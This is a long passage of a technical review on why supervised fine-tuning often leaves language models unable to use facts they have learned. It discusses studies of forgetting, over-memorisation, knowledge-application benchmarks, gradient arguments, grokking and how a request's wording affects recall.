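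The benchmark scores also can't show whether the models now reason correctly. In one sample, the theorem-trained model finds the right roots of a cubic equation, 3, 5 and 7, even though it expands one side wrongly and then writes a factorisation that does not match its own polynomial. The accuracy gains are large enough to take seriously, but they are weak evidence that the models have learned to check conditions.

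### Does fine-tuning suppress background knowledge?

A model can also fail because it never uses a rule it has learned. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Synthesis by Design* that this happened to Qwen-2-7B, which scored lower on the MATH benchmark after they fine-tuned it on mathematics.

The 39,000 training examples were built from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. A language model translated each worked solution into Python code. Harder problems came from adding steps to the code and having the model turn the result back into a question with a solution. After two epochs of full fine-tuning, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 67.6% to 78.0%, but its accuracy on MATH fell from 46.2% to 39.7%.

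Xu and colleagues also trained the same model on samples of equal size from five other mathematics datasets, and its MATH score fell each time, to between 23.9 and 40.8%, so their own data were not especially harmful. Two other base models, Mistral and Llama 3, improved on MATH with all six datasets, but their scores started below 5%, partly because they were poor at following instructions, and so had much less room to fall.

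Xu and colleagues then counted the MATH problems that Qwen solved before fine-tuning but failed afterwards, which made up 9.1% of the test. The overall score fell by only 6.5 points, so about 2.6% of the test must have been problems that Qwen solved only after fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages earlier abilities. They suggest that fine-tuning suppressed the model's ability to retrieve and apply mathematical knowledge, but they did not test this hypothesis.

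They support it with only one pair of answers. The problem gives a function with f(x + y) = f(x)f(y) and f(2) = 9, and asks for f(5). Before fine-tuning, Qwen identifies the equation as a property of exponential functions, takes f(x) = 3ˣ and gets 243. The fine-tuned model's answer is shorter and never mentions exponential functions. It correctly computes f(4) = 81, then wrongly sets f(3) = f(4)/f(2) = 9 and gives 81 as the final answer.

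The example fits the hypothesis, but the failure can also be explained without it. Dividing f(4) by f(2) gives f(2), not f(3), so the fine-tuned model misapplied an equation that the problem supplied. It could have reached the answer without knowing anything about exponential functions. Since f(1) × f(1) = f(2) = 9, and f(1) cannot be negative because it is the square of f(½), f(1) = 3 and f(5) = 9 × 9 × 3 = 243. The failure could come from suppressed knowledge, bad algebra or writing too little.

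A direct test would be to put the relevant mathematical knowledge in the prompt for each problem that the model can no longer solve. This should help more if the model has stopped retrieving that knowledge than if it has started making more algebra mistakes.

### Similar scores with less flexibility

Fine-tuning may also narrow a model's reasoning without changing its test score. To study this in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA on 100,000 mathematics problems derived from GSM8K and MATH. They compared checkpoints saved after 3 and 10 epochs of the same training run.

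Their main measure, apart from accuracy, was perplexity on the reference solutions of the test problems. For a problem x with a solution y of |y| tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/|y|) log p(y | x)),

where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the whole solution. Perplexity is high when the model finds the solution's wording unlikely. A problem can have several correct solutions, so a model can still reach the right answer by its own route when it gives the reference solution a low probability.

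GSM8K accuracy was 75.6% after 3 epochs and 76.4% after 10, but perplexity was more than four times as high after 10. Ruan and colleagues call this over-memorisation. They attribute it to the loss raising the probability of each token in the training solution at the expense of every alternative, including tokens that would begin another valid solution.

The later model was also more sensitive to wording. The researchers added a harmless opening, such as a sentence about tackling the problem step by step, and averaged accuracy over four such openings. The earlier model dropped by 1.5 points, to 74.1%, and the later one by 4 points, to 72.4%. The later model's answers also varied less across repeated samples for the same problem, and it was more often confident when wrong.

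On six mathematics and science benchmarks further from the training data, the average fell from 60.2 to 58.1%. About half of that drop comes from a multiple-choice science test where the score fell from 17.9 to 12.0%. Both scores are below chance, so many of the marks lost there were probably lost to answers in the wrong format. The later model did better than the earlier one on another of the six.

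Averaging the weights of the two checkpoints produced a model that recovered the lost performance, scoring 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the more distant benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues did not ask either model to state or retrieve the theorems behind its solutions. Their results are evidence that long training makes a model less flexible, but they don't show whether it also makes knowledge inaccessible.

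### Misjudged conditions in professional questions

Mathematics benchmarks rarely show whether a model lacks a rule or misapplies it. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *KLEAR*, using questions in Korean, many of them based on professional and technical examinations. They began with 7,340 existing multiple-choice questions and found that 61% required only recall. Three Korean models gave 5,808 wrong answers in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used the models' reasoning to classify 59% of these as failures of knowledge and 30% as failures of application, in which the model had the relevant knowledge but misused it.

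Questions that require more judgement also tend to require different knowledge, which makes such figures hard to compare. Kim and colleagues therefore wrote new versions of existing questions that require the same knowledge but make it harder to apply. A language model listed the facts and rules needed for each original question, and the new versions could require only those. In some of the 287 new questions, a single rule applies, but the model being tested has to infer that the case meets the rule's condition. In the others, two or more rules seem to fit, and the model has to decide which one applies.

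One set of questions covers how investigators recover traces of accelerants, such as petrol, from fire debris. In the adsorption method, charcoal captures the vapour on its surface, while in the headspace method the investigator collects or analyses the gas above the sample directly. In the original question, charcoal hangs above the debris and the task is to name the method, which is adsorption. The version with competing rules has the same answer but adds a hot water bath, which suggests steam distillation, and a later step in which the analyst puts the charcoal in a solvent, which suggests solvent extraction.

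The Korean model A.X K1 described the methods correctly and mentioned the charcoal, but chose the headspace method because the vapour collected above the sample. When the researchers added definitions of all four methods to the prompt, it switched to solvent extraction. It answered correctly only after they also added that the method depends on how the vapour is captured, not where.

The three Korean models gave 514 wrong answers to the new questions. GPT-5.4 classified 67% of the wrong answers as failures of application on questions where one rule applied, and 73% on questions where rules competed. In most of these failures, as in the fire example, the model stated the right rule but got its scope, condition or exceptions wrong.

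These percentages describe questions designed to produce such errors. Kim and colleagues based most of the new questions on ones that at least two of the three models had failed, and kept a new question only if GPT-5-nano, a weaker OpenAI model, also got it wrong. In the original examinations, misjudged scope accounted for about 24% of wrong answers, a smaller share than misremembered facts.

The researchers also tested the models with the missing help supplied. The table gives average accuracy for the three Korean models and for two leading commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

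| Models and type of question | Question alone | With three relevant facts | With facts and how they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean models, one rule | 49.1% | 86.8% | 92.7% |
| Korean models, competing rules | 37.0% | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Commercial models, one rule | 91.7% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Commercial models, competing rules | 87.1% | 91.9% | 95.7% |

Extra guidance on how the facts apply helped most on questions where rules competed, as expected if the difficulty was in judging the case. But the facts alone removed about three quarters of the Korean models' errors on one-rule questions and half of those on questions with competing rules. That effect is surprisingly large if most of the errors came from models that already had the knowledge.

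An earlier check by Kim and colleagues on the original questions raises the same doubt. Supplying the correct knowledge to two of the Korean models fixed 91% and 85% of the answers that GPT-5.4 had attributed to a misremembered fact, and 76% and 79% of those it had attributed to misjudged scope. A model may state a rule well enough to pass the classifier without having learned exactly when the rule applies, and so still benefit from seeing the condition in exact words. The distinction between a missing rule and a misjudged condition is therefore less sharp than the classification suggests.

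The commercial models made far fewer mistakes. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 92% of all the new questions correctly without help, although it may have had an advantage because other OpenAI models wrote and checked the questions.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a less artificial test that scores models' medical advice on 2,756 cases from online medical communities. The criteria for each case are based on the advice of verified doctors. A model gains points for meeting a criterion, such as identifying the likely cause, and loses points for errors such as suggesting antibiotics for a viral infection. The best of 38 models, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%. A low score doesn't always mean bad advice, since the criteria depend on what particular doctors chose to write.

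Yan and colleagues attribute 35 to 48% of failures to models not fitting medical knowledge to the patient's circumstances, and call this the dominant problem, ahead of gaps in factual knowledge. But they also report that 84% of the models did worse on cases that appeared after their training data ended, and that giving models retrieved medical text recovered much of this loss. They take this as evidence that knowledge gaps, rather than poor reasoning, cause the failures. Both findings can be true if missing knowledge explains the decline on newer cases and poor application explains the largest share of errors overall. They do not support the claim that models now know enough medicine and only need to apply it better.

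Neither KLEAR nor LiveMedBench shows that SFT causes these errors. Both tested finished models that had been through several stages of training, and neither compared a model before and after fine-tuning. One of the medical models in LiveMedBench, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%, almost the same as the general model GPT-OSS 120B at 25.0%, but the two come from different developers and differ in much more than medical training. To isolate the effect of medical fine-tuning, researchers would have to compare a medical model with the general model it was built from, on cases where both can state the relevant rule.

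## Why training on question-answer pairs stops at the pair

A model can fail to use a rule because it misjudges when the rule applies. Facts such as a drug's target or a novel's author have no such conditions, but fine-tuned models still fail to use them. A common explanation is that the model overfits. It learns to produce each answer in response to its training prompt, and nothing in the training pushes it to learn more. The loss function makes this plausible, but experiments show that the explanation is incomplete.

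### The loss on a single answer

Before it outputs a token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If z_k is the logit of token k, the model gives that token the probability

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For a prompt x whose right next token is y, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −log p(y | x),

with the natural logarithm. The gradient of the loss measures how the loss responds to a small change in each logit. *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) derives it in a few lines, and the result is the predicted probability minus the target:

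∂loss/∂z_k = p_k − t_k.

The target t_k is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. Training changes the weights to move each logit against its gradient, so a logit with a negative gradient rises.

Suppose that "Marta" is a single token and that the prompt is "Who wrote *The Glass Ferry*?"

| Probability of "Marta" | Loss | Gradient on its logit | Sum of gradients on all other logits |
|---|---|---|---|
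| 0.05 | 3.00 | −0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

At a probability of 0.99, the push on the right logit is 95 times weaker than at 0.05.

The effect on other prompts weakens too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula from Ren and Sutherland for how one training step on prompt x changes the model's predictions for another prompt x′. To a first approximation,

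change in log-probabilities at x′ ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

Here η is the learning rate and G is the gradient from the table. K measures how strongly a weight change that moves the logits at x also moves those at x′, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. K may be large for a close rewording such as "*The Glass Ferry* is a novel by", in which case training on the question also teaches the completion. But G multiplies all of these effects, so the spread to other prompts slows once the model has fitted the pair.

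The weights can keep changing after the gradients become small, because the probability never quite reaches 1 and common optimisers such as AdamW rescale small gradients. The formula also doesn't show what the model has learned by the time the loss is low.

Two models can both give "Marta" a probability of 0.99 after the training question. One contains a table that matches this exact question to this answer. The other has linked the book to its author and can use that link for any request. Both have a loss of 0.01 and a gradient of −0.01 on the right logit. Their outputs differ only on prompts outside the loss calculation, so the loss alone cannot favour either model. Which one training produces depends on other things, such as the pretrained weights, the optimiser and the rest of the data.

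Some fine-tuned models handled reworded questions and intersection questions well, so fine-tuned models must memorise something less specific than the exact prompt. It must still be too limited for them to answer chaining questions.

### Words that occur together

A model could handle many rewordings by learning which words go together. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that fine-tuning on plain statements mostly teaches these word associations. They would also explain why a model in FineTuneBench gave the 2024 temperature at Dodger Stadium when asked about 2030, since the two questions share nearly all their words.

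Zhang, Li and Wu invented 20 pairs of facts, each giving a country's capital and the animal that the capital was famous for. In one pair, Andoria's capital was Copperton, and Copperton was famous for its lions. They wrote two kinds of training text. The narrative text stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings. The referencing text relied on the facts without stating them. Each passage gave several cities a colour and then stated the colour of Andoria's capital. The colours changed between passages, so the model couldn't memorise them. To predict the final colour, it had to know that Copperton was the capital and find Copperton's colour earlier in the passage.

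After training, the researchers compared the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after the same words with "not" added. Models trained on the narrative text gave Copperton a much higher probability than other cities, but that probability was almost the same with and without "not". Models trained on the referencing text gave Copperton different probabilities in the two sentences.

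The models also answered questions, with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Model and training text | Direct question | Multiple choice | Chaining question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion, narrative | 100% | 58.2% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, referencing | 100% | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| Gemma, 7 billion, narrative | 100% | 53.1% | 36.2% |
| Gemma, 7 billion, referencing | 95.0% | 98.8% | 81.2% |
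| Llama 3, 70 billion, narrative | 100% | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion, referencing | 97.5% | 100% | 91.2% |

The models trained on the narrative text could produce every answer unaided but still missed about half the multiple-choice questions, even though recognition is usually easier than recall. Multiple-choice answers are letters, so learning to follow "Copperton" with "lion" helps less. The 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the smaller ones, although it was trained with LoRA and they were not.

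The referencing passages differed from the other text in co-occurrence, but they also made the model use each fact as a step towards predicting the colour, much as a chaining question does. The large gains may therefore come from this practice as much as from breaking up pairs of words.

In another experiment, Zhang, Li and Wu tested more directly whether an early fit blocks further learning. They trained on the narrative text until the loss stopped falling, then reset the upper two thirds of the layers to their pretrained weights, which made the loss jump, and trained on the same text again. For the 8-billion-parameter model, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58% to 71% and chaining accuracy from 39% to 51%. Training only the lower third of the layers from the start barely changed chaining accuracy and lowered multiple-choice accuracy.

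These results support the gradient argument, because the model learned more from the same text once the loss was high again. But the main comparison has no run that repeated the second round of training without the reset, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Chaining accuracy also remained far below the 92.5% reached with the referencing text.

The advantage of referencing text was smaller on real facts recently added to Wikipedia. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 61% of multi-step questions correctly after training on ordinary statements and 75% after training on the referencing version. It already knew many of these facts, since it answered 81% of the single-fact questions correctly before fine-tuning.

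### Learning only what the task requires

A broader explanation is that a model learns whatever helps with the task in each example but can't use the other information in the same text. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) takes the term from research on rats in the 1920s to 1940s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but ran straight to them when they later became hungry or thirsty. The paper argues that language models mostly lack this ability.

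Lampinen and colleagues predict what happens when a model trains on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" followed by the question "Who did Plato teach?"

| Question | With the sentence in the prompt | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Wrong |

They tested the prediction on 12-layer models trained from scratch. One model learned 20,000 statements about 1,000 entities, along with the reversals of 19,800 of those statements. It could produce the other 200 facts in the trained direction and could reverse a fact in its prompt. But it answered almost none of the 200 reversed questions from memory, even though the 19,800 reversals gave it plenty of evidence that the relations worked in both directions.

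A second experiment used 4,096 codebooks, each matching 40 input symbols to output symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook's matches, some used it to encode a string, and some did both. For certain codebooks, the researchers left some matches out of every encoding, so those matches appeared only in lists.

The model showed the Knowing–Using Gap in a very simple setting. It could recite the matches it had seen in lists, and could encode strings with them when the list was in its prompt. It could also use the codebook's other matches from memory to encode new strings. But when a string needed only the matches it had seen in lists, and the list wasn't in the prompt, it almost always failed.

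These models were trained with the loss on every token, including the lists, so the failure does not come from ignoring part of the text. Larger training batches did not help. Putting the relevant training document back into the prompt solved both tasks, although the researchers chose the document, so the model did not have to find it. The model also needed practice using facts from its context. When the training data lacked documents that stated a fact in both directions, accuracy on the reversals was only about 12%, even with the right document in the prompt.

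A weakness of the hypothesis is that it predicts failure when a new task differs enough from the trained one, but gives no way to measure the difference. In a larger version of an earlier animals-and-objects dataset, models reversed facts fairly well when related facts pointed to the answer, but did worse when the wrong options shared those associations.

Information that a training task never required can sometimes become usable. Lampinen and colleagues also discuss a 2023 result that seems to contradict them. A model learned from separate documents that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. It could then answer in German when prompted as Latent's AI. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a chain of associations may explain this, and note that success rates in such studies are usually low.

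### Training long after a perfect fit

A model can keep learning after its training loss is low. In some cases, accuracy on new examples rises long after training accuracy has reached its maximum, which researchers call grokking. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found it for questions that require chaining facts, in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*.

The researchers trained 8-layer models from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities, along with many chaining questions and their answers. They kept 5% of the facts out of the chaining questions, so those facts appeared in training only on their own.

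One run used 7.2 chaining examples for every non-reserved fact. The model fitted all its training data after about 14,000 steps, and up to that point it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of new chaining questions about the non-reserved facts. After training for about 50 times as long, it answered nearly all of them correctly. With 18 chaining examples per fact, accuracy on new questions reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting the training data. Adding more data at the same ratio did not change this pattern.

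Wang and colleagues explain the delay by comparing how much two solutions must store. A model that memorises everything needs an entry for each of the 38,000 non-reserved facts and for each chaining example, or about 312,000 entries when there are 7.2 chaining examples per fact. A model that looks up one fact and then the next needs at most two copies of each fact, or 76,000 entries. Memorising is faster to learn, but weight decay, a common setting that continually shrinks the weights, gradually favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay sped up the change, as this explanation predicts.

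The same reasoning suggests why SFT on single facts gets no such benefit. Without chaining questions in the training data, a model that memorises every pair has no extra answers to store, so learning to combine facts wouldn't save any storage. This may be why longer training improved chaining so little in the experiments of Dai and colleagues. Longer training doesn't always improve plain recall either, and the next section describes forms of request that kept failing despite it.

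In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, grokking did not extend to chaining questions about the reserved facts. Accuracy on these stayed at zero even after 2 million steps. The model looked up the second fact in its upper layers, and nothing in training led it to store the reserved facts there. Grokking did extend to reserved facts on a task that compared a property of two entities, where the model could look up both values in the same layers. A later section examines the failure of facts to spread between layers.

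Changing the training data can remove this limit. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained the same type of model on a smaller set of facts and included a second copy of every fact. A placeholder token shifted this copy to the position where the second fact is used in a chaining question. After long training, the model answered chaining questions about the reserved facts perfectly. It failed when only the reserved facts had a second copy, and without chaining examples it could not chain even the other facts. The model needed both practice in chaining and a format that connected the reserved facts to that practice.

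Pretraining may provide such practice, so a model that can already chain facts might also chain newly taught ones. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, using models that reuse the same layers several times and had learned to chain even reserved facts. They fine-tuned the models on 2,000 new facts, mixed with 8,000 old facts and chaining questions about the old ones.

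The models could often use a new fact straight away as the first step of a chaining question, but they failed when it was the second step. They could use it there only after another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts. Their skill at combining old facts therefore did not fully transfer to new ones.

These experiments also help test whether the answer-only loss causes the failure. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained models with the loss on either the answer alone or every token. A standard 8-layer model and two designs that reuse their layers answered at most 1.2% of chaining questions about reserved facts with either loss. Zhang and Chen then built a model that runs through its layers twice. The first run passes the second an ordinary token representing the entity that links the two facts.

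With the answer-only loss, the best versions of this model answered nearly all the questions. With the loss on every token, one version that had succeeded before never learned to answer them. Another reached 78% accuracy on average but later got worse, even while it could still recall both facts. Chatterjee and colleagues had left open whether weighting the tokens differently would help models use new facts. In this artificial setting, including the prompt tokens in the loss lowered accuracy.

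All these models were small and learned from symbols instead of ordinary language. They show that a model can reach low loss whether it memorises facts or combines them, but a large pretrained model may need a very different number of steps or chaining examples.

### Memorising first and generalising later

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", which a later section tests against experiments with reinforcement learning, treats memorisation and generalisation as opposites. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found that one can prepare the way for the other. (This is a different group from the one behind FineTuneBench.)

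The researchers invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as a person's mother or a book's author. In the first phase, a model memorised pairs of names joined by a meaningless token, a different one for each relation. For example, given "Gene Finley" and the token for motherhood, it learned to produce "Cody Ross". In the second phase, they fine-tuned the model on a few ordinary questions, such as who Gene Finley's mother is. They then asked it about people who had not appeared in the second phase, in wordings it had not trained on.

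After 20 epochs of memorisation, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 36% of the ordinary questions correctly. It then trained for one epoch on 50 facts per relation, using one wording for each relation, and its accuracy on new wordings rose to 76%. With ten training wordings, it reached 91%. The model also answered questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although all the training questions were in English. All eight models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters, improved substantially in the second phase.

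More thorough memorisation led to better results. The table shows this for the facts about authors, again with 50 facts and one wording in the second phase.

| Epochs of memorisation | Accuracy with the meaningless token | Later accuracy on new wordings | Later probability of the right answer on new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 100% | 89% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 0.62 |
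| 20 | 100% | 98% | 0.69 |

The model had memorised every pair after 6 epochs, but training it for 10 still raised its later accuracy. After 10 or 20 epochs, it needed only a single fact with a single question, repeated for eight epochs, to reach about 75% accuracy on new wordings.

This is hard to explain if the first phase produced only a table of prompts and answers. The meaningless token gave the model one consistent way to reach all the facts of a relation, and the second phase seems to have connected ordinary questions to it. The token's hidden states became more similar to those of related questions but not to those of unrelated ones, which supports this explanation. When the model memorised the pairs without a token between the names, it did not generalise.

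The method was also far more accurate than ordinary SFT for the same number of training tokens when both learned from only one question wording. With ten wordings, both reached about 90% accuracy, but SFT needed twice as many tokens.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model still had difficulty using the facts it had memorised. After Wu and colleagues trained it on reversed questions for some of the facts about mothers, it correctly answered only 26% of the reversed questions about the others. A model trained with ordinary SFT answered 1% correctly, while a model given the fact in its prompt answered 100% correctly.

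The model also had to combine a fact about someone's mother with one about where a person studied. It answered 14% of these questions correctly without prior memorisation, and the same share after memorising the facts about mothers for 5, 10 or 15 epochs. Only the run with 20 epochs scored higher, at 36%, which is weak evidence of a steady benefit. With both facts in the prompt, the model scored 95%.

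Zhang, Li and Wu present memorised associations as an obstacle and Wu and colleagues present them as a foundation, but their measurements disagree less than their conclusions. In both studies, a memorised association was enough to answer direct questions but was far less reliable when the model had to combine facts. Both studies also raised the loss again, and further training then taught the model something new. Zhang, Li and Wu raised it by resetting layers, while Wu and colleagues did so by introducing, in their second phase, questions the model could not yet answer.

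Once a model has memorised its training pairs, the loss gives no further reward for connecting a fact to other questions. This explains why training on pairs can produce perfect answers and little else, but not which other questions the model will be able to answer. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, one more fact-and-question pair enabled the model to handle most new wordings of the memorised facts. He and colleagues taught a model new facts that it could use in the first step of a chaining question but not in the second. To explain such differences, researchers have to examine how a question's form leads the model to a fact and where in the network the fact is available.

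## Why recall depends on how the question is worded

### Memorised texts that questions could not reach

A model that has memorised a text word for word may be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography used six sentences to give the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work, always in that order. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and then asked it the same kinds of question about the other half.

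The model could predict the first token of nearly every detail in the biographies, and full fine-tuning made it almost perfect on the questions it trained on. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about people who were not covered in fine-tuning. Using a larger model and repeating the biographies many more times did not help, but varying the pretraining text did.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Accuracy on people without training questions |
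|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a fact from a model's hidden states. With one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the details that came before it, such as the birth date and university. A question gives only the person's name, so those cues are missing. The model correctly answered 33% of the questions about birth dates, which came straight after the name in the biographies. With five varied and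 shuffled biographies per person, the probes could identify all six details almost perfectly as soon as the name appeared.

Varying some people's biographies also made other people's facts easier to recall. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the added people. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general English text instead did not have this effect.

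Mixing questions about half of the people into the training text from the start also worked. The model then answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that developers should vary important texts and include questions during pretraining, because fine-tuning often comes too late. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* that paraphrases helped only with smaller training batches, and that blog posts, textbook passages and questions about the same material helped more than paraphrases.

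### Practising questions before learning the facts

These models had no knowledge beyond the biographies. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, tested whether the timing of the questions also matters for a model with ordinary pretraining. They used two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. The test questions were about 256 of these articles. The models could be trained on questions about the other 1,720.

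| Training, in order | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Test articles | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| All articles and practice questions mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Practice questions mixed with their articles, then test articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| None, but with the right article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

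Practice questions helped much more when they came before the test articles than after them. The smaller model reached 48.1% when it was trained first on the questions alone, then on the questions with their articles, and finally on the test articles. In the usual order, with the test articles first, repeating those articles during the question phase left the score at 30.2%, so forgetting does not explain the weaker result.

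Jiang and colleagues also varied the order within the practice phase. When they kept the three repetitions of each item together, placing questions before their article gave 38.2%, and placing them after it gave 27.2%. The difference shrank to less than three points when they cycled through the whole set three times. This is expected if order matters, because from the second cycle on, every article follows its questions whichever comes first within a cycle.

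Practice on other topics helped as well. The smaller model correctly answered 36.9% of the film questions after practising on articles about other subjects, compared with 23.6% when the questions came last. After the same kind of practice, it correctly answered 58.1% of questions about the biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's dataset, instead of 29.6%.

In this study, training on questions after the articles helped slightly, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li had found it almost useless with unvaried biographies. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 had already learned from its pretraining data how to answer questions from memory. Their results do not show what the early practice changes. It may lead the model to store later facts in a form that is easier to recall, or it may teach the model a general skill of answering questions about any fact it has stored.

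### The same facts after different practice

Jang and colleagues separated learning a fact from learning to answer a particular form of request. They worked mainly with Pythia-410M, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI, and trained two copies of it in two stages.

In the first stage, both copies learned the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy trained only on statements such as "The capital of A is B." The other trained on the same facts in five forms: the statement, the entry "Capital of A: B.", a question with its answer, a short dialogue, and the instruction "Name the capital of A" followed by the answer. Both copies trained on the same amount of text.

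In the second stage, both copies trained on the same text, which gave the capitals of 1,000 new countries only as statements. The researchers then tested 300 of these capitals with eight request forms. The table shows averages over eight pairs of training runs.

| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is (the trained form) | 99.5% | 99.7% |
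| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0% | 22.7% |

When questions were worded in the trained form, both copies recalled the new capitals equally well and assigned the right answers about the same probability. The difference in the list form must therefore come from the first stage, before either copy had seen the new countries.

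However, the first-stage practice taught the model to answer a family of similarly worded requests, which is far from being able to answer however someone asks. The list form is the practised entry "Capital of X:" with a dash in front, and "The capital of X:" has the same ending. The two forms that share no pair of neighbouring tokens with the practised ones improved much less, and one rewording of the statement got worse.

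Practice on false capitals, or on currencies instead of capitals, also improved recall of capitals. Jang and colleagues averaged the scores on the list form and on "The capital of X:". The average was 1.2% after practice on statements only and 98.5% after practice on the five forms. It was 68.1% when the first-stage entries paired each country with another country's capital, and 94.4% after practice on currencies. The amount of text and the mix of forms differed between these conditions, so the gap between 68.1% and 98.5% does not isolate the effect of wrong answers. But the 68.1% average still shows that the model can learn how to answer a request form from facts that are no use to it later.

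More training on the new statements did not make up for the lack of this practice. Jang and colleagues trained the statements-only copy for four times as many steps in the second stage, and it still got nothing right in the list form in any of the eight runs. This fits the overfitting account in the previous section, because the model already predicted the capital after the trained wording.

Adding a small number of examples in other request forms greatly improved accuracy. In another experiment, the model practised only statements in the first stage. In the second stage, the researchers wrote some of the new facts in the five forms. They tested only facts that had appeared as statements. Accuracy on the list form rose from 0 to 12.2% when 1% of the new facts were in the five forms, to 38.1% with 5%, and to 74.4% with 20%. When the researchers instead rewrote 5% of the facts as other kinds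 of statement, accuracy was only 0.3%, so variety helps with a request form only if it includes something like that form.

### The last words of a request

The statements-only copy's accuracy depended heavily on how a request ended. Changing the list entry to "- Capital of X is" raised it from 0 to 94.8%. Jang and colleagues compared sixteen request forms by how many tokens just before the answer matched the trained sentence. Average accuracy was 2% when only the last token matched, 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before a request did not change which forms worked.

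Word choice mattered as well as the ending. "The capital in X is" and "The chief city in X is" match the trained sentence equally closely by this count, but the model answered 89.1% of prompts with the first wording and 8.5% with the second. It had learned to respond to the word "capital", but seldom to a phrase with a similar meaning.

Because the ending has such a strong effect, Jang and colleagues examined the hidden state at the last token of the request, which they call the context state. The model predicts the answer from this state. They ran the list request in the statements-only copy, but replaced its context state at an early layer with the one from the trained form. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Putting the list request's context state into the trained form lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. Using a random state of the same length did not restore any answers, and neither did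 replacing the state at the country's name.

Accuracy was still 95.1% when the researchers took the replacement states from requests about other countries, so the states did not work by already containing the answer. The later layers must have obtained the country from the rest of the prompt. States from requests for a currency or a population worked almost as well, but it is less certain that the later layers also obtained the relation from the prompt, because the model in this test had learned only each invented country's capital and had no stored currency to confuse with it.

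Part of the effect comes from the token itself. Before the first layer, the hidden state contains only that token, so replacing the state there is the same as changing the colon to "is". In later layers, the state contains more than the token. At layer 4, a state from the sentence opening "The weather today is" restored 73.4% of the answers, but at layer 6 it restored only 1.8%. States from requests about other countries still restored 70.1% at layer 6. By then, recall seems to depend on the state containing some sign that the request is about an entity.

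The researchers then looked for a simpler change with the same effect. They used prompts that named a country c but no particular relation, and averaged the difference between two context states over many countries:

u = average over c of [h("The value of c is") − h("The value of c:")].

Here h is the context state. They added this direction to the state of the failing request,

h′ = h + s · u/‖u‖,

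where ‖u‖ is the length of u and s sets the size of the change. Since u is the same for every country and says nothing about capitals, it can't supply an answer. Adding it still raised accuracy on the list form from 0 to 92.1%. For birth years, a direction calculated from capitals worked almost as well as one calculated from birth years. A single difference between "is" and a colon therefore accounts for most of the failure in this model.

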